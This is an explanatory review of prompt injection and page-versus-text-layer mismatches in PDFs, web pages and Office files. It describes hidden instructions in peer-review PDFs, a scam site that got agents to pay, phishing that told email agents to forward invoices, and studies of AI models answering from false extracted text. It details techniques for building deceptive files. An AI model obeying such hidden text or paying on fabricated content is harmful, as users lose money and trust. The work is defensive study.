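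Publishers disagreed on whether reviewers could use AI. In July 2025, Elsevier prohibited it, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. Of 100 leading medical journals in a 2024 survey that Lin cites, 46 banned AI in peer review, 32 permitted some use and 22 gave no guidance.

ICML, the machine-learning conference mentioned in section two, was clearer. It called hiding a prompt to obtain a favourable review scientific misconduct (quoted in Willison, 2025). ICML did not allow reviewers to use language models that year, so an author might have argued that a hidden prompt could affect only reviewers who broke the rules. The organisers compared hiding a prompt to bribing a reviewer who is not supposed to accept bribes. They made an exception for hidden prompts that detect AI use.

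A year later the conference used that exception itself. At ICML 2026, one group of reviewers had agreed not to use language models, while another could use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers checked the first group. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each submission and added a hidden instruction to the PDF telling a model to include both in its review. A reviewer who read the page would have no reason to use those phrases, but one who gave the PDF to a model and pasted in its answer might submit them unread. There are about 14 billion possible pairs, and the organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. A person also checked every flagged review in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

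The check found 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use models, about 1% of all reviews. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the agreement. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. But the true number of violations was probably higher than the check found, because news of the method was public for nearly the whole review period and a reviewer could avoid detection by editing the text.

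NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also used hidden prompts in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist assigned eight papers to review, who objected that such traps presume bad faith and damage the trust that reviewing depends on. The organisers said they couldn't discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective.

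ICML's use of hidden instructions suggests that they are not always hostile. ICML put them in every submission, including papers that went to reviewers who were allowed to use AI, so honest users' assistants received them too. An assistant that did its job by warning its user about the hidden text would also have exposed the trap. Agarwal and colleagues describe the instruction as visible only to a language model, but a reviewer who relies on a screen reader might have heard it.

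### Websites that ask agents for money

In July 2026, hidden instructions turned up in fraud. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report by the security company Zscaler, describes two deceptive websites. One posed as documentation for a programming package and filled its pages with keywords so that searches for help would find it. It used hidden text to tell AI agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error. It repeated the claim in its structured metadata, which search engines use to classify a page but browsers do not display. An agent that trusted metadata more than ordinary page text would have given the claim extra weight.

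Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit and ran it in an isolated environment with no real money at risk. The agent paid when it used four of the 26 models tested (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The site also showed the payment request to human visitors, and Zscaler reports no comparison with a copy of the site without the hidden text, so the result does not show how much that text contributed. Some of the four models might have paid without it.

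There is little sign that the scam made money. The site asked for about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, but its wallet had received only larger payments, possibly from earlier schemes. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the low price may have been deliberate, since a few dollars would be unlikely to trigger a fraud alert or exceed an agent's spending limit.

The other website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text included instructions for models to treat it as the official site and rank it first. Zscaler again tested 26 models, and none accepted the fake when they also had the real site's address and content, even though the hidden text was still there. Without that information, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page provided.

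### An invoice with a second recipient

Some hidden text in email contains no instructions. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI* describes phishing emails with tiny passages about sportswear or a love story, apparently meant to make an AI spam filter judge the message harmless. A researcher had seen "a few dozen" distinct cases in one week, but none that worked. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found emails aimed at both people and their AI assistants.

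On 22 October 2026, Sublime Security observed a campaign that closely resembles the invoice example in section one. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* dates the company's report on the campaign to 26 October, and Trent (2026) gives a detailed account in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*. The emails went mainly to financial controllers and carried invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a cybersecurity company, along with messages supposedly from the target's chief executive or a co-founder. A fabricated reply chain made the request look like part of an earlier conversation, and an expiring 10% discount added pressure.

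The emails also contained an instruction for any AI agent reading the inbox. The senders wrote it in tag characters and styled the passage so that mail programs would hide it even if they could display those characters. It told the agent to forward the email and its attachment, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the target's company. The request was modest compared with stealing data or making a payment, but an invoice forwarded from the controller's mailbox could enter the payment queue looking as if the controller had approved it. A rule against sending mail outside the company would not have stopped the agent from forwarding it.

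Sublime Security tried the hidden instruction on several models. Some never mentioned it, some included it in their summaries, and some flagged it as an attack and advised the user to report it. The first result is the hardest to interpret, because the mail software may have removed the tags before the model received them, or the model may have ignored the instruction. Trent doesn't say how many emails were sent and reports no case in which an agent forwarded one.

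### The sixth problem

James Howard's experiment with an algebra quiz gives a clearer view of what an assistant does after it notices hidden text. As Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, explains, the quiz had five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. Howard made two PDFs whose pages looked the same. Quiz A was an ordinary file. The text layer of Quiz B contained several additions, including a sixth problem that did not appear on the page:

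t² − 11t + 24 = 0

This equation is harmless. It factors into (t − 3)(t − 8) = 0 and has the solutions 3 and 8. The other additions were more suspicious. They included a request for an AI solver to name its provider and version, a request for a cryptographic signature, and an instruction borrowed from *The Shining*. Howard also reversed, in the underlying text, the order of two visible questions.

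Howard gave each PDF to two assistants, Claude and Codex, in a fresh session, with the same request for a complete worked answer sheet including the optional challenge. The request did not mention hidden text. With Quiz A, both assistants solved only the five problems and the challenge. With Quiz B, both also correctly solved the sixth problem.

Neither Claude nor Codex had mistaken the hidden problem for part of the printed quiz. Claude wrote that the problem was in the text layer but not on the page, and that it had included it for completeness. Codex also said the problem was not part of the visible quiz and added, "Embedded AI-directed notes are treated as document content, not instructions." Both acted consistently with that rule for the other additions and did not identify themselves, attempt the signature or repeat the line from *The Shining*. They also kept the visible questions in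 their printed order, which they could have done from the question numbers without seeing the page.

Howard tested each assistant only once on each PDF, so the results don't give a failure rate. The experiment also didn't control how either product processed the files, and the answer sheets don't show all the steps behind the answers. They do show that an assistant can notice hidden text, tell the user about it and still act on it.

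Codex's stated rule helps explain why the assistants solved the sixth problem. The rule separates notes addressed to an AI from the rest of the document, and by that test the problem is ordinary content. The user had asked for answers to the quiz, and the hidden text added a problem to the quiz the assistants read, so they did the extra work by following the user's request. A wrong total on an invoice gets past a defence against commands in much the same way.

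Claude's choice is defensible for an answer sheet. The user had asked for a complete one, and a teacher who read the note could quickly cross out the extra answer. Still, it would have been safer to leave the problem out and mention it, since the teacher could easily have asked for the answer if the problem was genuine. The case for leaving the extra item out is stronger when it is an action. If an agent finds a sixth charge in the text layer of an invoice that shows five, pays all six and mentions the discrepancy afterwards, it has been as candid as Claude was, but the user finds out too late to stop the payment.

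## Which version reaches the model

Claude reported that Quiz B's sixth problem was missing from the printed page, which it could do only because it had some way to learn what the page showed. Many systems don't give their model any way to do this. If the ingestion pipeline passes on only the extracted text, even a very careful model can't notice that the page differs from it.

A simple rule can decide whether a model receives text or page images. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes software at a Japanese university hospital that converts attached PDFs and Office files to text, without OCR or layout analysis, and gives that text to the model. If a scan or fax has no text layer, the model reads its pages as images instead. The software uses whatever text exists without checking whether it matches the page. For the invoice in section one, the model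 would receive $7,250. If the office's scanner had never run OCR, the same sheet would have no text layer, and the model would read $1,250 from the image.

Developers prefer text mainly because of the cost. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, puts extracting text at roughly a hundredth of the price of rendering a document and having a model read the images. *IntraGuard* (2026), a study of reviewers who give papers to chatbots, also cites cost and describes what a typical pipeline does after extracting the text. The pipeline may cut off the end of a long document and delete text that looks like a header, a watermark or a duplicate. It then splits the rest into chunks and passes on those that seem relevant to the question. Any of these steps can drop the balance due from an invoice, even if nobody has tampered with the file.

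### Four families of mismatch

Liu and Ming's study of PDFs is the most detailed measurement of which text reaches the model. They started from a machine-readable description of the PDF standard and had a language model suggest places where programs might interpret a file differently, which they treated as guesses to test. Of the 532 groups of test files they generated, 72 made different PDF programs extract different text. After merging groups with the same cause, they confirmed 25 kinds of mismatch in which the page looked normal but at least one program extracted text that differed from what the page showed. Fourteen had no close counterpart in earlier work on PDFs and language models.

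In three of the 25 kinds, text declared in the file overrides the letters drawn on the page. The file can declare this text in the table that maps codes to characters or in the replacement text meant for accessibility. Nothing on the page is hidden, and there may be no extra passage for a filter to remove.

Hidden text, the subject of section three, accounts for eleven kinds, more than any other family.

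Eight kinds involve font decoding, where the file lacks some of the information that links its codes to characters, so extractors have to guess. One test page displayed "ABC", but some programs extracted "CAB". On another, ordinary Latin letters could come out as Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. Anyone who sees the extracted text would notice the second error, but a check that only compared which letters were present would miss the first.

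The last three kinds concern reading order.

### Six fragments in two orders

Liu and Ming illustrate a reading-order mismatch with six fragments in two columns:

| Left column | Right column |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| C | D |
| E | F |

A person reading across the rows gets A, B, C, D, E, F. The file stores the whole left column before the right one, so a program that follows the stored order returns A, C, E, B, D, F. Every fragment is visible on the page and appears exactly once in the text.

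Suppose A and B are "Charges" and $7,250 on an invoice, C and D are "Deposit paid" and $6,000, and E and F are "Balance due" and $1,250. The extracted text then runs "Charges, Deposit paid, Balance due, $7,250, $6,000, $1,250", which puts "Balance due" immediately before $7,250. A careful model might match the three labels to the three amounts correctly, but one that took the number after "Balance due" would overpay by $6,000. If the extraction led to that reading, it would fail the soundness condition from section one, even though nobody had added a word.

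Always reading across the rows wouldn't solve the problem. Readers of a two-column newspaper article finish the left column first, so a program that read across would join unrelated half-sentences. The extractor has to distinguish tables from columns of prose, and the coordinates in the file aren't always enough to do that. In Liu and Ming's tests, only some programs recovered the visible order.

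### What got through

The researchers first ran 25 single-page files, one for each kind, through 16 PDF tools. Ten of these tools can both display a page and extract its text, so the researchers compared each tool's displayed page with its extracted text. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest mismatches, for 9 of the 25 kinds, and PDFium had the most, with 22. Acrobat's count was lower partly because its text export failed altogether on some pages, which the study recorded as a separate problem. The other six tools prepare text for later software, and each let through between 10 and 20 of the kinds.

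A mismatch in a tool matters only if it changes an answer, so Liu and Ming then tested seven commercial services through their APIs, the interfaces developers use to build on a model. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.2, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and the Chinese models Kimi K2.6, Qwen-Long and GLM-5.1. Some test documents looked like short news items, but their extracted text contained a claim that did not appear on the page. Liu and Ming asked for a two- or three-sentence summary of these. For other documents, they asked for a short answer, such as a reference code, that differed between the page and the text.

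A service counted as exposed to a kind of mismatch if the model gave the extracted claim or answer in at least one of ten separate calls. This lenient criterion made little difference to the result, because 161 of the 169 combinations of service, kind of mismatch and task that ever succeeded did so in at least eight of the ten calls. The researchers also checked every successful summary and excluded those that only warned about hidden text. As a control, they repeated the requests 1,260 times without the mismatches, and no model produced the false claim or answer.

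Every service was vulnerable, to between 12 kinds of manipulation (Gemini 3) and 21 (GPT-5.4). Ten of the eleven hidden-text kinds worked on Gemini 3 but none of the font-decoding ones did, whereas all three reading-order kinds worked on Qwen-Long. Liu and Ming attribute these differences mainly to the software that prepares the PDF for the model. The consistency of the results across repeated calls supports this explanation, since a model weighing doubtful evidence would probably vary more from call to call.

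According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, Anthropic's *PDF support* and Google's *Document understanding*, the three companies' APIs give current models both the extracted text of a PDF and images of its pages. If the tested routes worked as documented, the models had an image of the correct page and still gave the extracted answer, so the pipeline let the false text in but wasn't the only reason for the error.

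The counts are also not failure rates. The study gives every kind of deceptive PDF equal weight, and a different catalogue would give a different total, so Gemini 3's 12 out of 25 doesn't mean that about half of all deceptive PDFs would fool it. A service with 12 is not necessarily much safer than one with 21, because an attacker needs only one kind that works reliably. The benchmark doesn't measure how often such files occur in ordinary use or how often people would catch the resulting error. Liu and Ming reported their findings to all seven companies, and the models they tested in spring 2026 are no longer the newest.

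### The same model by another route

If the pipeline matters as much as Liu and Ming think, the same model should behave differently depending on how people reach it. They compared the APIs with each company's web chat and, for two models, with a cloud provider that resells access. The table gives how many of the 25 kinds each route was exposed to.

| Model | API | Web chat | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
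| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 | 17 (Azure) |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 | Not tested |

No route was consistently safer. Kimi and Qwen were each exposed to 17 kinds of mismatch through the API and three or four fewer in web chat, although the Qwen comparison used two different models. A Claude user who moved from the API to the website would be exposed to four more. A company that tested GPT-5.4 through Azure would miss four kinds that could reach the same model through OpenAI.

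Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were all exposed to the same 15 kinds, despite their wide range of ability. This is probably the best evidence for Liu and Ming's explanation, since one would otherwise expect the strongest model to catch something the weakest missed. GPT-5.5 was exposed to 18 kinds, three fewer than GPT-5.4. Those three kinds involved text that was off the page or too small to see, and Azure had stopped the same three for GPT-5.4. This suggests that the improvement came from a new filter in the pipeline more than from better judgement in the model.

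Some organisations run models on their own computers to keep documents private, but desktop applications have extractors too, so the problem remains. Liu and Ming tested two of these applications, Ollama and LM Studio, by inspecting the text each one prepared for its model. The extracted version was present for 16 kinds in Ollama and 17 in LM Studio, which also timed out on three others. These figures describe the models' input, not their answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. Both applications ignored replacement text, which protected them from false replacements but would also deprive their models of the accurate ones that authors supply for accessibility.

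A user usually can't see which extractor a product uses, but the mismatches offer a clue because different programs make different errors. A four-page test file was enough to tell all 16 of Liu and Ming's tools apart. An auditor could use such a file to learn what kind of text a service gives its model, although not necessarily the exact program or version. The product's own description of its extractor may be less reliable. In one Kimi web chat, a PDF library appeared in the visible log, but the answer didn't match what that library extracts.

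### When a long file changes the route

Gemini's web chat was exposed to none of the 25 kinds when Liu and Ming's test documents were one page long, but to 21 when the documents were 120 pages long. Rendering may explain the one-page result, since the misleading text would never enter the conversation if the product gave its model only an image of the page. Liu and Ming lengthened the documents with harmless filler and kept the deceptive page at the end. Gemini's web chat was still exposed to none of the kinds at 40 and 80 pages.

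The product most likely switched from images to extracted text somewhere between 80 and 120 pages. Liu and Ming inferred the switch from the answers, without access to Google's software, and suggest that cost was the reason, since every extra page adds another image to process. The extracted text differed from the API's. The long PDF exposed the web chat to six font-decoding kinds, while the API had been exposed to none. The user received no notice of the switch.

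Anthropic publishes a similar limit in *Upload files to Claude*. Claude analyses both the text and the visual elements of PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only the text of PDFs between 101 and 1,000 pages. A supplier who adds a one-page appendix to a 100-page contract could therefore unintentionally stop Claude from analysing its visual elements. A published limit is better than an unannounced switch because a user who knows about it can split the file, but few people are likely to check a help page before uploading a contract.

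A developer's settings, as well as a PDF's length, can determine whether the model receives page images. On Amazon Bedrock, one interface gives Claude only a PDF's text unless the developer turns on citations, a feature that links answers to passages in the source. A developer who doesn't need citations could leave them off without realizing that this also removes the page images. Anthropic estimates that a three-page PDF takes about 1,000 tokens (the units in which companies measure and price text) in the text-only mode and about 7,000 in the full mode, which includes the images.

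In ChatGPT, whether the model sees the images in a PDF can depend on where the user puts the file. According to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, as it stood in early December 2026, ChatGPT can analyse text and images in a PDF attached to a chat, but may not automatically include embedded images from files saved to a project. An accountant who keeps invoices in a project could therefore get a different answer from a colleague who attaches the same invoice to a message. These arrangements also change quickly, so a test run in June would be a poor guide to how ChatGPT handles an invoice in December. In June, only Enterprise customers had visual reading of PDFs, according to OpenAI's *Visual Retrieval with PDFs FAQ*. On other plans, ChatGPT extracted the text and discarded the images, according to OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ* at the time.

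### Office files

The model often receives only the text of Word documents and slides. OpenAI and Google both document this behavior in their APIs, and OpenAI recommends converting a file to PDF if its charts matter. Converting the file also gives the model images of the pages.

In an example from Li's study of how extraction affects these formats, a spreadsheet stores a budget total of 1,000,000 but displays it in thousands, a common accounting convention, so a reader sees $1,000. Widely used extractors ignore the display setting and return the stored number. If a manager approves what looks like a $1,000 budget, an assistant acting on the file may use a figure a thousand times larger. The stored number may well be the true one. An honest accountant would make the page and the text agree by labeling the column "in thousands", and without that label the display is misleading.

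The reading-order problem is clearer in slides, because the file format sets no order for text boxes and every extractor has to choose one. Li examined ten widely used extractors and found 19 places in Office files where at least one extractor read text that a person can't see, and 12 where at least one dropped text that a person can see.

Li then built five misleading scenarios, none containing an instruction to the model, and tried them on four chat assistants and four coding agents. Every assistant and agent was misled by at least one scenario, and Gemini by all five. The spreadsheet display setting alone fooled every chat assistant, and all but one of the coding agents, at least nine times out of ten. The coding agents write their own scripts to open a file, so they could have looked up how the spreadsheet displays its numbers, but evidently they didn't always do so.

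### A web page about bins

Web pages go through similar extraction. Adrian Saxton's *Hidden prompts in web content* (2026) describes an experiment that shows what one home-built system received. The test page looked like a council's notice about bin collections. It gave a subscription price of £52 a year, £40 for a second bin, and different collection days for the north and south of the district. Saxton also planted six instructions that asked AI assistants to write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to an outside address, start another agent and tell the user that the subscription was free.

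Four of the six reached the model as ordinary page text. Three of those were invisible to a person: one in a section that browsers don't display, one in white text on a white background and one in an element one pixel across. The fourth was a visible note. The extractor kept all four because it collected the page's text without applying its styles. It left out the other two, a comment in the page's code and an image description, because it didn't treat either as page text. Their omission was more luck than protection, and an extractor that drops every image description also drops the ones that honest authors write for blind readers.

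Other routes would have given the model different content. A screenshot would have contained only the visible note. The accessibility tree would probably have included the image description and the white lettering but not the undisplayed section. Text extractors also vary. Arcjet's *Can AI assistants actually read your documentation*, a software company's account of its own tests, reports that some assistants apply a page's styles and remove hidden elements while others don't. So Saxton's figure of four out of six applies to the extractors in that system, not to AI assistants in general.

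Removing hidden text would still leave mismatches in the visible text. *WebFovea* (2026) describes a web agent that reads its answers from screenshots and uses the page's text only to verify them. Some sites the agent visited store digits as rare characters that only the site's own font draws as numbers. On such a site, a text extractor would return a price that no model could read, but a screenshot would show the digits.

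On 15 September 2026, Saxton asked about the bins in three ways: from a phone, through a run configured like the system's scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. All three gave the correct prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. Saxton then checked the system and found no new files, tasks, sent mail or agents.

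Saxton was pleased with the result but doesn't rely on it, because the next page will use different wording. The system has a separate safeguard, a program that runs outside the model. Once any part of the system has read a web page, the program refuses that part's requests to write, send or execute anything for the rest of the run. The program never had to intervene in this test, but Saxton also checks it by replaying requests it should refuse.

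This safeguard doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so it would also have stopped an agent that believed the planted instructions. But it restricts only actions, not answers. If the hidden text had given the subscription price as £25 and included no instruction for the model to flag, an assistant could have told Saxton the wrong price without writing, sending or running anything.

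## Which version a model believes when it receives both

Some of the models that Liu and Ming tested apparently answered from false text even when they also received an accurate image of the page. Other researchers have studied this kind of conflict more directly in vision-language models, which accept both images and text. They usually pair a picture with a false description and record which one the answer follows. The results describe what models do and do not establish which input a model should trust.

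### "Blind faith in text"

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 5,500 questions about everyday photographs, scanned documents, mathematics problems and the brands on web pages. Each question came with text that supported the right answer, supported a wrong one or was irrelevant. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors.

Deng and colleagues also put each question to the model with only the image and with only the text. Where those two answers differed, they checked which one the model gave when it had both. With false text about photographs, the open model LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave the text-based answer in 86% of the cases where it chose either answer. The figure was 83% for Claude Haiku, 27% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude Sonnet. The researchers called the tendency "blind faith in text", which describes the weaker models much better than the stronger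 ones. On mathematics problems, the figure rose to 49% for GPT-4o and 29% for Claude Sonnet.

LLaVA-NeXT's preference for false text about photographs fell from 86% with a 7-billion-parameter language model to 68% with a 34-billion-parameter one. Putting the text before the image increased the preference for text in another model, Phi-3.5. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text had little effect, lowering its average preference for text from 16.8% to 14.2%.

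Further training worked better. Training LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, some with misleading text, raised its accuracy on photographs with false descriptions from 29% to 71%. Deng and colleagues suggest that the original preference for text came from training on far more text than images.

### Models that favour the picture

Four months later, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, reported that some models favour the image instead. They showed four models mismatched pairs, such as a photograph of a dog with a caption calling it a cat, and asked what was in the image or what the caption said. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when reporting the caption than when describing the image, often naming the pictured object when asked for the caption. Qwen2.5-VL's preference varied by dataset. On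 one set of ordinary photographs, it reported the image correctly 92% of the time and the caption 86%. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, the figures were 35% and 98%.

The models' internal activations contained the information needed to answer correctly. Simple classifiers trained on those activations could identify both the pictured object and the captioned one, and could tell whether the two matched. This doesn't show that the models used that information, so Hua and colleagues altered individual attention heads, small components that carry information between parts of the input. In Qwen2.5-VL, they multiplied the output of one head at a time by ten. The table shows the results for ordinary photographs.

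| Head strengthened | Correct when asked about the image | Correct when asked about the caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 86.0% |
| "Router" head | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Image-promoting head | 96.3% | 55.0% |
| Caption-promoting head | 73.5% | 96.3% |

The router head favoured whichever input the question asked about, while the other two pushed the answer towards one input regardless of the question. Since the researchers changed the heads directly, this is evidence that the heads help cause the choice. They are only part of the explanation, though, since strengthening the router head raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images from 35% to just 45%.

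### Separating strong evidence from bias

A model might follow the text because the text is more convincing or because the model gives text extra weight. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations. They used 2,765 questions about documents, photographs and real-world scenes, each with an image that supported one answer and a passage that supported another. They blurred each image at six levels, from no blur to a radius of 32 pixels, and replaced 0% to 100% of the passage's words with random ones, in steps of 20%, giving 36 versions of every question. As one input got worse, the models' preferences shifted gradually towards the other.

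For each version, the researchers measured how strongly a model preferred the text's answer to the image's answer. They expressed this as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the text answer's probability divided by the image answer's probability. The value is positive when the model prefers the text's answer, negative when it prefers the image's, and zero when it has no preference. They measured this with the question alone, with the passage added, with the image added, and with both added.

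In simplified notation, P is the preference with the question alone. T is the change when the model also sees the passage, and V is the change when it sees the image instead. The predicted preference with both, S, is:

S = aT + bV + P

The rule comes from Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating a belief given new evidence. If the passage and the image are independent pieces of evidence about the answer, their effects add up, and a perfectly calibrated observer would set both a and b to 1. Barua and colleagues let the weights differ, as psychologists have done to describe people who rely too much on sight. T and V change with each question and each level of damage, but a and b stay fixed for a given model and type of question. The ratio a/b therefore measures a consistent bias, and a value above 1 means a bias toward text.

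### A green light described as red

One of the questions asks for the colour of a traffic light that is green in the image and red in the passage. Suppose the evidence has the average strength that the researchers measured for Qwen3.5-4B on undamaged real-world scenes. Then T is 4.77, V is −1.65 and P is −0.10. The model's fitted weights for such scenes are 0.477 for text and 0.707 for images, so:

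S = (0.477 × 4.77) + (0.707 × −1.65) − 0.10 = 1.01

A log-odds of 1.01 means that the model favours "red" by about 2.7 to 1. The model gives visual evidence about one and a half times the weight of textual evidence, but it still follows the text because the passage supplies almost three times as much evidence as the image. The image would have to supply nearly twice as much evidence as it does now to produce a tie. If both weights were 1, the odds in favour of "red" would be about 20 to 1.

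To test the rule, Barua and colleagues estimated the weights from versions with at most one damaged input, then predicted preferences on new questions with both inputs damaged. The rule explained 80% to 86% of the variation for three models and 69% for Gemma3-4B. A rival rule, in which the model follows whichever input makes it more confident, did much worse, so the models seem to blend the two inputs. Fixing both weights at 1 also gave worse predictions. The fitted weights worked almost as well when the researchers blacked out pixels and made the passages vaguer instead.

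The next table gives the range for each model across the three types of question. The evidence ratios are for undamaged inputs.

| Model | Text evidence relative to visual evidence | Weight on text relative to weight on images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.4 to 2.7 | 1.06 to 1.45 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.4 to 3.8 | 0.96 to 1.27 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.4 to 2.9 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 1.9 to 3.1 | 0.56 to 0.65 |

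Text was the stronger evidence in every case, probably because a passage states its answer while an image has to be interpreted. Models could therefore show much of the "blind faith" that Deng and colleagues observed without being biased towards text. The same rule is also consistent with models favouring images, as in Hua and colleagues' study.

"Evidence" here means how far an input moves a model's answer, so a model that reads images badly will get weak visual evidence even from a clear page. The researchers also shrank the document scans to about a fifteenth of their original pixel count to match the photographs, which probably made small print harder to read than in an ordinary PDF. They scored two fixed answers instead of letting the models reply freely. In a check where the models reasoned before choosing, their consistent choices agreed with the measured preference 75% to 82% of the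 time. The rule also held for three larger models, but the largest had only 12 billion parameters.

### Charts and strange pictures

In tests on larger commercial models, the preferred input also changed with the task. *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) paired 229 charts with written reports that gave different answers. When the chart was slightly blurred, GPT-5.6-Luna followed the report in 3.5% of the answers that matched either source, and Gemini-3.5-Flash in 14.4%. With heavier blur, both models followed the report much more often.

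GPT-5.6-Luna, by contrast, favored typed text when Ghosh and colleagues gave it one arithmetic problem as typed text and a different one as a picture of text. With both inputs clear, 60% of its usable answers were to the typed problem in one run and 66% in another. This test is closer to the case of a screenshot and its text layer because both inputs are text, but the model was choosing between two unrelated problems. The prompts also required a single answer, so the results don't show whether either model would have pointed out a conflict.

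The wording of the false text can matter even more than the task. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) paired 499 pictures that defy common sense with false text supporting the ordinary answer. GPT-5.1 scored 26% with the image alone and 8% with false text written by Gemini 3 Flash, even though the prompt told it to give the image priority. When GPT-4o wrote new false text for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68%. A single figure for a model's text bias is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the text.

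GPT-5.1 did best, at 84%, when it described the picture before seeing any text and then reconciled the two in a second step. Kimi-K2.5, however, scored 59% with that procedure and 64% when it could also see the text during the first step.

### Two versions of one document

Most readers know that a caption is someone's statement about a photograph and can be wrong. A text layer is supposed to contain the same words as the page, and a model usually gets no warning that it might not. The rendered page and its text layer also normally come from the same author and file, so they are not the independent evidence that Barua and colleagues' rule assumes. A model that added them together as if they were independent would become too confident when they agreed.

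These experiments also did not include an adversary who adjusts the text until a model accepts it. In one test with adversarial web pages, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that adding a screenshot to the accessibility tree did not significantly change how often attackers misled the agent.

Even without a planted conflict, a second version of a document doesn't always help. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (Pottanigari, Kharaghani et al., 2026) tested four models on ordinary documents of up to 50 pages, given as OCR text, page images or both. On a company's support articles, GPT-5.4 scored 66% with text, 68% with images and 73% with both. On a public collection of longer documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 63% with text and 69% with images, but 62% with both. Errors in the OCR text may have misled it, or the longer input may have made the right passage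 harder to find. Across the models and collections, 19% to 25% of questions were answered correctly from only one of the two formats, so a model given both can often gain from the second version if it picks the right one.

### The screen against the page's structure

*Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of what agents do when a screenshot conflicts with the structured text behind it. For each of 120 questions about real web pages, the researchers changed one piece of text in the DOM and left the screenshot alone. On one page, a button showed "Reservations" on the screen but "Budget Truck" in the DOM. Seven models answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly from the screenshot alone. When they had both versions, GPT-5.4 gave the DOM's answer 55% of the time and GPT-4o did so 72% of the time. Misreading the screen explains little of this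 preference for the DOM, because GPT-5.4 still switched to the DOM's answer on 51% of the questions it had answered correctly from the screenshot. In a similar test, two people who saw both versions followed the structured text only 3% of the time.

GPT-4o had done far better in Deng and colleagues' web page test, where it followed a false brand name in the HTML in under 1% of conflicts. The screenshot probably supplied much stronger evidence there, because a brand often appears in a page's logo, colours and text, while a button's label may appear only once. Deng and colleagues' warning about errors may also have helped.

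Similar conflicts occur without any tampering. Zhang and colleagues searched 38 live websites for places where the DOM and the screen differed. In 42 confirmed cases, from 11 of the sites, a clock, counter or ticker had changed between the DOM capture and the screenshot. Four open models gave the outdated value in 38% to 88% of these cases. When the DOM contained a different description of something on the screen, such as a screen-reader label, the models followed it at most 8% of the time. They seem most vulnerable when the text looks like another value for the same item, as the $7,250 in the invoice's text layer does.

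Relying on the structure can also be sensible. When the researchers blurred the relevant part of the screen and left the structure correct, one model recovered the true value in 95% of cases and another in 100%.

Order and instructions had a much larger effect on GPT-5.4 than on the models in Deng and colleagues' study. GPT-5.4 followed the DOM 55% of the time, but only 24% when the screenshot came first and 10% when it was told that the screenshot was authoritative. A similar instruction barely helped four open models that had to act by choosing from a list of the page's elements. They still chose the wrongly labelled item in 92% to 97% of conflicts.

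Which version an agent follows can depend on how it specifies its target. On Android apps, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the false structure in 98% of conflicts when it had to identify its target by text label, but in only 11% when it gave a position on the screen. However, when it gave positions, it chose wrongly 43% of the time even when the screen and the structure agreed.

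## Detecting disagreement by comparing the two versions

Models often answer from false text even when they also have a correct image of the page. Several researchers have therefore used separate software to compare the two versions before the model reads the document.

In the basic check, software renders the page as an image, recovers the words with OCR, aligns them with the extracted text, and flags any material difference. For the invoice in section one, OCR would return $1,250, but the text layer would contain $7,250, so the software could stop the invoice before an agent paid it.

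Deciding which differences are material is harder than finding them. The false total and the harmless export error in section one ("descripton" for "description") each differ from the correct text by one character. A rule that ignored one-character differences would miss the fraud, but flagging them all would also report every small OCR mistake.

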